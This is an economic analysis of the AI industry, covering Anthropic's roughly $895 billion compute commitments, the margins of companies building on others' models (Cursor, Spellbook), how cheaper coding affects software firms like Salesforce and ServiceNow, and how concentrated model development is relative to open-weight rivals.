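Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that the spending extends over about two decades. The total covers purchase commitments and leases, some of them signed after September 30, and $121.3 billion of it is for Google's cloud service. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of that amount.

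Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

The burden depends on how soon the payments are due. The table shows the revenue Anthropic would need to keep its third-quarter ratio of 1.72 if the $895.4 billion were spread evenly over different periods.

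| Payments spread over | Compute per year | Revenue needed per year | Compared with third-quarter revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $45 billion | $77 billion | 1.1 times |
| 10 years | $90 billion | $154 billion | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | $179 billion | $308 billion | 4.5 times |

Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments would come to hardly more a year than Anthropic already spends on compute, which was running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter. But the payments are unlikely to be that even. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips, which alone come to $32 billion a year.

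Even the five-year case requires less revenue growth than Anthropic achieved in the past year. But if prices halved, usage would have to grow ninefold for revenue to grow 4.5-fold.

Such commitments turn a marginal cost into a fixed one. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion, compute costs of $50 billion and other costs of $20 billion, for a profit of $30 billion. Then revenue falls by 40% because customers use less. If compute costs fall in proportion, the developer still makes $10 billion. If it has committed to paying the full $50 billion, it loses $10 billion.

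Customers have shown little sign of leaving so far. By Anthropic's measure of net revenue retention, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. But this growth came during a boom, and customers who can increase their use ninefold in a year without a long contract can also reduce it quickly. Anthropic is trying to limit this risk by offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years, which lowers its margin but makes its revenue more certain.

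It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they ended the day at just over $97, which implies an offer price of about $83. Together, the reserve and the offering come to at most $228 billion, about a quarter of the commitments. That would cover several bad years if the payments are spread over two decades, but little more than one if they are due within five years.

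A developer with too much capacity could rent some of it to other companies. This would work well if its customers had moved to a rival that needed more chips. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, renting would work badly, and several developers could have idle capacity that they had to pay for anyway. Competition could then push prices towards short-run marginal cost, too low for any of them to recover the cost of training.

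## The margins of companies that build on other firms' models

A price war among model developers would help their business customers. Many of these customers build products on the models and pay for them by the token, so the developer's price is part of their own marginal cost.

### How a supplier's price becomes a marginal cost

An application company's marginal cost of completing a task is

c = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + other direct costs

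Suppose a company sells AI contract reviews for $10 each. A review takes ten calls to a model, and each call uses 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, so the input for each review costs $1.60 and the output costs $0.40. If hosting, support and payment fees add another $1, the marginal cost is $3 and the gross margin is 70%.

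If Anthropic's estimated gross margin of 85% applied to this model, Anthropic would spend about 30 cents producing the $2 worth of tokens, and most of what the application company pays for tokens would be its supplier's gross profit.

Improving the product can also raise its marginal cost. If a more thorough version of the review used three times as many tokens, the marginal cost would be $7 and the gross margin would fall to 30%. A new feature in ordinary software rarely raises marginal cost this much.

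### What the surveys found

ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. It puts their average gross margin at 45% in 2025 and projects 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. The previous edition, based on a December 2025 survey, gave 41% for 2024 and projected 52% for 2026. Most of that survey's respondents were in the US and had revenue under $100 million, according to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data*.

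ICONIQ, an investment firm, says that some of the companies in its report are in its own portfolio. It also led a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in 2025. The executives reported their own companies' margins, and companies whose AI products had already failed were unlikely to take part. About a third of the respondents were building something other than applications, so the averages are only a rough guide to application companies.

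In *The State of AI 2025*, Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, compared two small groups of startups. Gross margins averaged about 25% in the fastest-growing group and about 60% in a group with steadier growth. Bessemer chose both groups for their success, so neither represents AI startups in general.

All of these averages are well below the 76% median for listed software companies. Those companies typically have fixed costs of about 77% of revenue. An AI company with a 53% gross margin and the same ratio of fixed costs to revenue would lose 24 cents per dollar of revenue.

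Falling token prices alone could explain the improvement that ICONIQ projects. At a gross margin of 45%, direct costs are 55 cents per dollar of revenue. If 30 of those cents paid for tokens, the 40% fall in token prices that Zhu estimates for one year would raise the margin to 57%. If margins rose by less, companies were probably using more tokens or cutting their own prices.

### Heavy users on a flat plan

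Unlimited plans, like other bundles, become less profitable as marginal cost rises. The table shows a coding product that sells for $20 a month, and tokens are the only direct cost it includes.

| Subscribers | Tokens per subscriber | Revenue | Token cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 light users | $4 | $16,000 | $3,200 | $12,800 |
| 150 medium users | $20 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 50 heavy users | $200 | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 |
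| All 1,000 | | $20,000 | $16,200 | $3,800 |

The heavy users are 5% of subscribers and use up 70% of the profit from everyone else, which leaves an overall gross margin of 19%. If a new agent let the heavy users do twice as much, the company would lose $6,200 a month.

The company could instead include $20 worth of tokens in the plan and charge for any more at cost. Gross profit would then be $12,800 whatever the heavy users did. If they kept using $200 worth of tokens and paid for the extra, revenue would rise to $29,000 and the gross margin would be 44%. If they all left, revenue would fall to $19,000 and the gross margin would be 67%, but gross profit would be no higher.

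In June 2025, Anysphere changed the pricing of Cursor, its code editor with built-in AI. The $20 plan had included 500 fast requests a month, and Anysphere replaced them with $20 worth of usage at the model developers' own token prices. It said the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Some customers used up their allowance much sooner than they expected and received surprise bills. Anysphere apologized on July 4 and offered refunds.

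Cursor kept growing despite the dispute, and its annualized revenue passed $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion by November. But Anysphere was a private company and did not publish its margins, so outsiders could not tell how much the new pricing helped them.

### When the supplier also competes

A model developer can enter its customers' markets. In the example of the $10 contract review, the developer could sell its own reviews at a direct cost of $1.30 each, made up of 30 cents for tokens and $1 for everything else. But when it takes a review from an application company that uses its model, it loses the $1.70 profit it would have made on the tokens. It therefore gains from taking the review only if it charges more than $3, which is also the application company's marginal cost.

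If the two companies then cut their prices to $3, the application company would earn nothing. The developer would still make $1.70 on every review, whichever company sold it. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) similarly argues that in legal AI, the AI labs collect the rent while the application companies compete for attention.

The developer can also raise its token price. If the tokens for a review cost $4 instead of $2, the application company's marginal cost would rise to $5, while the developer's costs would stay the same.

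Both tactics work less well if the application company can switch to another developer's model. If it switched, the first developer would lose its token sales, but it would also have one less reason to avoid competing for the application company's customers. It could then profitably take those customers at any price above $1.30.

Developers also differ in how they treat large buyers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI a chance to be more flexible.

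Coding tools were an early case of a supplier competing with its customers. Anthropic supplied models to Cursor, then launched its own coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that Claude Code eventually surpassed both Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding startup Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, said that a single winner among model developers could "push around and stomp their customers".

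A supplier can also stop selling. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Forkast reports that two weeks later OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to end its supply to Cursor from November 12. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. The State of AI points out that Anthropic would have given up several billion dollars a year in demand by stopping, and that it buys computing power from SpaceX.

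### Spellbook and Claude for Legal

Spellbook sells software that drafts and reviews contracts in Microsoft Word. It charges per seat with no usage fee, according to Sacra's *Spellbook*, and pays OpenAI and Anthropic for their models. Each review therefore adds to its costs but not directly to its revenue.

Anthropic's undated case study *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude* describes a product that ran mostly on Claude models. Sacra estimates Spellbook's revenue at $80 million a year, or about $12.60 per review, but that revenue also has to cover the cost of answering more than 700,000 chat messages a month.

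Anthropic, which supplied Spellbook with models, then began competing with it by launching Claude for Legal, which also reviews contracts. Spellbook has since shifted a large part of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes article cited by Sacra. But OpenAI is not a neutral supplier either. In September, it had announced a version of its most capable model for legal work, which it offered to law firms as well as to legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026).

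Microsoft followed in October with more than 20 legal skills for its Copilot assistant, including contract review in Word. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to enter the legal market in five months. Spellbook reaches most of its users through Word, so Microsoft controls another part of Spellbook's product that Spellbook cannot easily replace.

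Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, argues that such launches bring his company customers. He told Asplund in the interview *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts* that weekly product demonstrations rose from about 200 to 450 after headlines about Claude's legal features. He thinks lawyers try a general chatbot and then want something more specialized.

This is weak evidence that competition from suppliers is harmless. Spellbook doubled its sales capacity in the same quarter, which probably accounts for some of the extra demonstrations, and not every demonstration leads to a sale. Stevenson gave the interview in early 2026, before OpenAI and Microsoft launched their legal products.

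### A model with one supplier and two application companies

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyze a market in which two competing firms build on the same developer's model. The developer first sets a price w for using the model and a price f for fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a firm's own data. Each firm then chooses how much data to use, V, and finally sets the price of its product, p. More data improves the product, so its quality is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the original model. Demand for firm 1's product is

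d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + φ(q₁ − q₂)

where θ measures how readily customers switch for a lower price and φ how readily they switch for better quality. Firm 1's profit is

(p₁ − w)d₁ − fV₁ − kV₁²

where k reflects the cost of preparing data. Fine-tuning also costs the developer computing power, but the model assumes that answering requests costs it nothing.

A version without fine-tuning is simple enough to solve by hand. If nobody buys at a price of a, each firm charges

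p = (a + (1 + θ)w)/(2 + θ)

and the developer does best by setting w at half of a. It then earns 2 + θ times as much as the two firms combined. In the table, a is $100 and sales are in thousands of units. In the last row, an equally good open-weight model is available for $20 per unit, so the developer cannot charge more than that.

| Price competition (θ) | Developer's price | Product price | Firms' gross margin | Profit of each firm | Developer's profit |
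|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $75 | 33% | $625,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 | $50 | $67 | 25% | $556,000 | $3.3 million |
| 4 | $50 | $58 | 14% | $347,000 | $4.2 million |
| 1, with an open-weight alternative | $20 | $47 | 57% | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |

When the firms compete harder on price, their profit falls and the developer's rises, because lower product prices increase the use of the developer's model. The open-weight alternative more than doubles the firms' profit, even if they never use it.

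Stronger price competition can raise the profits of firms that fine-tune another company's model. Qian and colleagues find that when these firms compete harder on price, they gain less from improving their products, so they fine-tune less. The model's developer responds by charging less for fine-tuning, and the firms can save more than they lose from lower prices on their own products. Stronger competition on quality, by contrast, always reduces the firms' profits and increases the developer's.

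In the model, cheaper computing also raises the developer's profit and benefits consumers, but it may reduce the firms' profits. When fine-tuning becomes cheaper, both firms do more of it, partly to win customers from each other. If their products improve equally, both firms pay for the extra work without gaining an advantage.

These results depend on assumptions that do not fit Spellbook well. The developer in the model has no rivals and does not sell to end users, while Spellbook can choose among suppliers, some of which compete with it. Spellbook also tried fine-tuning and abandoned it, and Stevenson says most of the value the company adds is in the software around the AI models. The version of the economic model without fine-tuning therefore fits Spellbook better, and it is most useful for showing how much the firms gain from having an alternative supplier.

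### Cutting the cost of tokens

Sending easy requests to a cheaper model can reduce the token bill. In the contract example, if a model at a tenth of the price can handle 60% of reviews, the average token cost falls from $2 to $0.92 and the gross margin rises from 70% to 81%. But if 5% of the cheaper model's reviews contain a mistake that costs $20 to fix, this adds an average of 60 cents per review across all reviews, more than half of the saving.

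Spellbook uses about 15 agent configurations for contract review alone, with expensive models for the most complex parts. To decide where to use a cheaper model, it has to test continuously, measuring how often lawyers accept each model's suggestions. It moved its main review feature from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more expensive Opus 4.6 because customers felt they had to run a review three or four times to find everything. The latest Sonnet costs half as much per token as the latest Opus, so if each run used the same number of tokens, three runs on Sonnet would cost 50% more than one on Opus. A company that charges per seat would have to pay the difference.

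Caching is a more certain saving because the discount is on the developer's price list. If all ten calls in a review start with the same 40,000 tokens and repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the input bill falls from $1.60 to $0.30. The total token cost is then $0.70 and the gross margin is 83%. To get the discount, the company has to put the repeated text first in each prompt and send the calls before the cache expires. But competitors can get the same discount, so much of the saving may eventually go to customers.

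Application companies can save more by using an open-weight model, either on their own chips or through one of the many firms that serve such models. The main cost is often adapting the model and testing whether it is good enough. If this costs $8 million a year and the open-weight model cuts the token bill by 70%, switching pays off only for a company that spends more than about $11.4 million a year on tokens. For companies above that threshold, switching replaces part of their marginal cost with a fixed cost, which makes their cost structure more like that of ordinary software.

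Cursor is large enough to benefit from having its own model, which gives it more control over its costs. Sacra reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. No supplier can take the downloaded weights away. Smaller companies have switched too. Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive expects to save millions of dollars, according to Quartz (2026). Lindy's margin would still suffer if customers noticed a drop in quality and left.

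Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can limit what the leading developers charge without winning much of the market. But that limit protects application companies only if the open-weight models are good enough for their customers. The average company in ICONIQ's survey uses about 3.3 models, yet the share using Anthropic's rose from 51% to 81% in six months. Many application companies apparently found Anthropic's models worth paying for, even with cheaper ones available.

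### Charging by use or by result

Application companies can also pass the cost of tokens on to customers. In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies that charge by use rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and the share that charge by result rose from 18% to 23%. Subscriptions are still the most common pricing method, and many companies combine two methods.

Charging by use protects a company from losses on heavy users, but it can discourage customers who worry about unpredictable bills. It can also reduce profit when token prices fall. A company that pays $2 for tokens and charges $3 makes $1 per task. If token prices halve and it keeps the same percentage markup, it charges $1.50 and makes 50 cents. Its gross margin is still 33%, but it needs twice as many tasks to earn the same gross profit.

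Charging by result means that customers pay only when the product succeeds. If each attempt costs a dollars and succeeds with probability s, and the customer pays r dollars per success, the gross margin is

1 − a/(sr)

A customer service agent might cost 40 cents per attempt and earn $1 for each problem it solves. If it solves 80% of problems, the gross margin is 50%. If it solves 50%, the margin drops to 20%, and if it solves fewer than 40%, the company loses money. The company keeps the savings from lower token prices until competitors force it to charge less, but it also has to pay for failures and agree with customers on what counts as a success.

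A company that charges per success also takes on the risk that an agent uses more tokens than expected. One company told ICONIQ that it had budgeted 10 cents a run for an automated task, but the cost rose above $1.50 as agents retried and corrected their own work. At a price of $1 per success, the company would lose money on that task even if every run succeeded.

Direct evidence that these methods raise margins is limited. Two-thirds of the companies in ICONIQ's survey said their costs and revenue per query had improved, and they credited better cost management, sending requests to cheaper models, and revenue growth. The survey does not separate these causes from the fall in token prices or compare companies that changed their pricing with similar ones that kept flat subscriptions.

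## Software profits when AI makes software cheap to write

AI can reduce a software firm's profit even if the firm's products contain no AI. The firm keeps its margins partly because a rival would have to spend heavily to build a comparable program before selling any copies. If coding agents reduce that cost, more firms can enter the market, and customers can write some of the software themselves.

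### From four firms to nine

Suppose a business program has a marginal cost of $5 and nobody would pay $105 or more for it. When the cost of entry falls to a quarter of its original level, the free-entry formula gives these results, with sales in thousands of units.

| | Entry cost of $400,000 | Entry cost of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 4 | 9 |
| Price | $25 | $15 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 67% |
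| Revenue per firm | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Revenue of all firms | $2 million | $1.35 million |

The price falls by 40%. The firms sell more copies, but their combined revenue falls by a third. Earnings before fixed costs fall from $400,000 to $100,000 for each of the original four firms.

The original firms can use coding agents too. If the $400,000 is a yearly cost of keeping a program competitive, each of them saves $300,000 a year. They keep that saving as profit until new firms enter. Once five more firms have entered, lower prices have eliminated all of that extra profit.

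But code is only part of the cost of entry. A new firm also has to connect its product to customers' other systems, pass their security reviews, provide support, and persuade buyers that it will still exist in five years. A fifth firm can enter this market only if the total entry cost falls by about 31%. If code is half of that cost and its cost falls by three quarters, there is room for five firms. There is room for only four if code is a quarter of the total, even if the code is free.

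According to INSEAD Knowledge, writing code is only 10% of the job, and the rest is maintaining, scaling and debugging it. This is a rule of thumb, and agents can also do some of the debugging and maintenance, so AI can probably reduce the cost of more than 10% of the work.

### How much cheaper software has become to write

The computing cost of writing code has fallen fast. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of a standard set of 225 coding exercises fell 39-fold, from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. But most of the cost of commercial software is people's time.

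Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what more than 100,000 developers produced on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers using all the tools, up to and including autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

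If developers' pay stays the same, 30% more releases means each one costs about 23% less. Even if the whole $400,000 entry cost fell by 23%, the example market would still have room for only four firms. The comparison is rough because a release is usually a new version of a program, not a new product.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code and decide when to release it. Their data end in early 2026, and newer agents help with more of these steps, so the current saving may be larger.

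A project called the Craft suite is an extreme example of the gap between code and a finished product. In 12 days in the fall of 2026, its contributors and their agents produced 12 applications with 2.6 million lines of code, aimed at programs such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. In its plans, the project rates the typical application as 50% ready for real work.

### New products and their users

More software is reaching the market. According to Demirer and colleagues, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. Monthly app releases on Google's Android store had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000.

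Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. An app that hardly anyone uses puts little pressure on other firms' prices. Some of the new apps may need more time to find customers. The study also leaves out business software, so it is weak evidence about companies like Salesforce.

Malo and colleagues searched for free, open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found up to 575, a third of them created after February 2025. Few seem to have taken many customers from the commercial products. On a popular installation service for Mac software, AppFlowy had 2.4% as many installs in 2026 as Notion, the note-taking program it imitates. Bruno did much better, with 54% as many as Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, but Postman's installs had still more than doubled since 2019. Bruno is also older than ChatGPT, so it is not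 clear that AI contributed much to its success.

### Customers who build their own tools

Malo and colleagues list the costs a customer takes on by building a tool instead of buying one:

cost of building = writing + testing + moving data + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures

Agents clearly reduce the cost of writing software, but their effect on the other items is less certain. A software company spreads all of these costs over many customers, while a customer that builds its own tool pays them alone.

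Building software in-house is most attractive to large customers, because the price of a subscription rises with the number of employees and the cost of building rises much less. If a tool costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, and a subscription costs $1,000 per seat per year, building pays off above 200 seats. If AI agents reduce the cost of building and maintaining it to $50,000 a year, building pays off above 50 seats. The seller could keep a customer with 100 seats by cutting its price to $500 per seat, so the option to build can lower the seller's profit even if few customers build.

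Some small companies have already replaced software subscriptions with applications built using AI. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* describes how Greenleaf Management, a real estate investment manager with about 55 employees, replaced Salesforce's customer relationship software with its own application. The application costs about $300 a month to maintain, and Greenleaf says it saves around $100,000 a year. Atonom, a startup with 45 employees, replaced a $40,000 Salesforce contract with a tool that it expects to cost $1,200 a year.

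These amounts probably leave out staff time. If a Greenleaf employee who costs $100,000 a year spent half their time maintaining the application, half the saving would disappear. Atonom's chief revenue officer also said nobody there was using Salesforce to its full potential, so the company had less to replace than a typical large customer would.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies are most likely to build simple utilities and applications that give them an advantage over competitors, and least likely to replace regulated or critical systems. The market research firm IDC (2026) also sees companies gradually moving towards building their own software where customers' needs vary widely and legal complexity is low.

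Surveys suggest that companies often build software instead of buying it, but they don't measure how much revenue sellers have lost. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 32% worked for organizations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it. A large company may buy hundreds of software products, so not buying one may save it very little.

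Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35% of teams had replaced at least some functions of a purchased tool. Retool sells software for building internal tools and surveyed its own customers and other builders, so its figure is probably too high for companies in general. In a 2026 survey by the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, 18.6% of the developers who built software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Many more were writing small scripts or tools for their own teams. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that cheaper development also makes it worthwhile to write software that nobody would have paid for before.

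Spending data show no general move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Official statistics value in-house software by what companies pay their programmers, so they would not capture any increase in how much each programmer writes. They would probably show a large loss of sales by software companies, but they end before most of the 2026 progress in coding agents.

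### Lower prices or higher costs

If competition were forcing established companies to cut prices, their gross margins should fall. But gross margins also fall when a company adds AI features that cost money to run. In the example below, a subscription initially sells for $100 and has direct costs of $17.

| | Price | Direct costs | Gross margin | Left after direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $17 | 83% | $83 |
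| AI features added | $100 | $22 | 78% | $78 |
| Price cut | $77 | $17 | 78% | $60 |

The price cut and the AI features each lower gross margin by five percentage points, but the price cut reduces gross profit by $23 per subscription, compared with only $5 for the AI features. Gross margin is therefore a poor indicator of price competition when direct costs are low.

Salesforce's gross margin on subscriptions and support fell from 82.9% in the six months to July 2025 to 81.4% in the same period of 2026. Revenue from subscriptions and support rose from $18.99 billion to $21.41 billion, and the direct costs of that revenue rose from $3.26 billion to $3.97 billion, according to the company's quarterly filing, reproduced by opencapital.sh. Of the additional revenue, 70% was gross profit, compared with about 90% at Atlassian in the second half of 2025.

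Lower prices alone could explain this only if Salesforce had cut its average price by about 8% and sold 22% more. That seems unlikely, because software prices have generally been rising. Software spending was forecast to grow by 14.7% in 2026, and an analysis cited in Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* attributes about nine percentage points of that growth to higher prices for existing software. This is second-hand evidence about the whole market, but it makes higher costs the more likely explanation.

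Salesforce's direct costs were about $300 million higher than if they had grown in line with revenue. AI features probably account for some of this. The purchase of Informatica, a data management company, probably does too, because companies usually spread the cost of acquired technology over several years and count much of it as a direct cost. The income statement doesn't separate the two.

Salesforce's operating margin has risen despite the lower gross margin. It was 22.8% in the quarter to October, up from 21.3% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Revenue grew by 13%, or about 8% without Informatica. Net income fell by 2.5% even though operating profit rose, so the fall must have come from items such as interest, taxes or investments.

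Salesforce's spending on research and development rose from $1.46 billion to $1.63 billion in the quarter to April, even though coding has become cheaper (Salesforce, 2026). Informatica's programmers account for part of the increase. As Sutton's theory would predict, Salesforce may also be using agents to develop more features instead of saving money.

The operating margin of ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office tasks, fell much more, from 17% to 9.5% in the third quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the cost of acquisitions. ServiceNow's revenue grew by 20.5%, which would be surprising if customers were leaving in large numbers or forcing it to cut prices.

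Contracts give some indication of whether customers plan to stay. Salesforce had $72.4 billion of contracted future revenue when its 2026 fiscal year ended in January, up 14%, while its revenue grew 10%. But contracts can also delay the loss of customers who decide to build their own software. If all customers have three-year contracts, only about a third decide each year whether to renew. If 15% of those leave, the seller loses 5% of its customers in the first year.

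### What the fall in share prices measured

A company's share price depends mostly on profits it has not earned yet. If investors expect profit to grow at a constant rate forever, the value of the company is

E/(r − g)

where E is next year's profit, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate. With r at 10% and g at 5%, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.2%, it is worth 14.7 times, a fall of about 26%, even if next year's profit is the same.

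The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* reports that ServiceNow's shares fell 13% in January even though its revenue had grown faster than analysts expected.

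Analysts then raised their forecast for software companies' 2026 earnings growth, from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by early October. By then the index had recovered and was up 5% for the year.

Some companies' shares dropped again in the fall, mainly because of weak forecasts. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*, a Chinese news article, reports that ServiceNow's shares fell more than 24% after its third-quarter results. Earnings were slightly below expectations, and ServiceNow predicted that growth in its contracted revenue would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. Salesforce's shares also fell sharply in December after it forecast revenue growth of 8% to 10% for its next quarter, which Wheatley (2026) calls soft in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

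Slower growth could be an early sign that customers are building more of their own software. It could also mean that they are spending more of their budgets on AI models, or that the boost from earlier acquisitions is ending. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that software shares could face their real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centers might make AI coding a bigger threat.

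## How concentrated the supply of AI is and which firms profit

When customers write their own software with coding agents, part of what they used to pay software companies goes to the firms that supply the agents. How much those firms keep depends on how many rivals they have and how many companies can sell them chips and data center capacity.

### Why model development may concentrate

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare model developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platforms entered, lost money for years and then dropped out, until one or a few were left in each market and could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra see a risk that AI will go the same way.

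Their first reason is the cost of training. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models has grown about 3.1-fold a year. In the simple version of Sutton's model, a market has room for √(S/F) firms, where S is customers' total spending and F is each firm's fixed cost. If F grows 3.1-fold a year and S doubles each year, a market with eight firms has room for six after one year and five after two. If S grows faster than F, there is room for more firms.

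Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether AI developers' revenue or their compute spending would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster. According to Sacra, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute spending was 4.3 times as high. But Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from rivals, so the growth doesn't prove that the market has room for more developers.

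A new developer also needs chips, and established developers reserve them years ahead. Anthropic expects to spend about $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031. A newcomer has to either sign large contracts before it has customers or pay the high short-term prices that hurt Anthropic's third-quarter results. It also has to hire researchers away from companies that can offer them more compute.

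Learning from users is a weaker argument for concentration. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models, and that one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback, rewarding a model for work that users like. This is a forecast, and the benefit of extra feedback may shrink quickly, as it does with search data.

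The argument most specific to AI is that a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, as Anthropic hopes to do. But faster progress doesn't by itself put a follower further behind in time, because a developer that reaches each stage four months late also gets the faster research tools four months late.

What grows is the difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about

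2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, the same lag would mean tasks four times as long. The lag itself would grow if the leader kept its best model for its own research, or had far more compute to run it on.

### What keeps the market open

So far, rivals have caught up quickly. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

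The leaderboard asks people which of two answers they prefer. If one model's score is Δ points higher, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points and Anthropic's by 54, so people would have preferred its answer to Google's 55% of the time and to Anthropic's 58% of the time. That makes the models close substitutes for everyday requests. The difference may matter much more on a hard task that only one model can finish.

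Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to disappointment with several Claude Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue over nine months, so its revenue can change a lot if a few of them move their work.

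Easy switching helps entrants, but it doesn't guarantee many developers. If everyone moves to the best model, its developer can have most of the sales, though perhaps not for long. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as much more crowded.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The comparison uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier.

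The result depends on the date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so customers who avoid Chinese models face a lag of about six months.

Other estimates are mostly longer.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
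| Raschka | General ability, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?* Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because public test questions can leak into training data. The analysis is older than Raschka's, but it suggests that three months is at the low end.

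The lag limits how long a developer can charge extra for a new ability. GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover OpenAI's research costs, which is longer than most of these lags.

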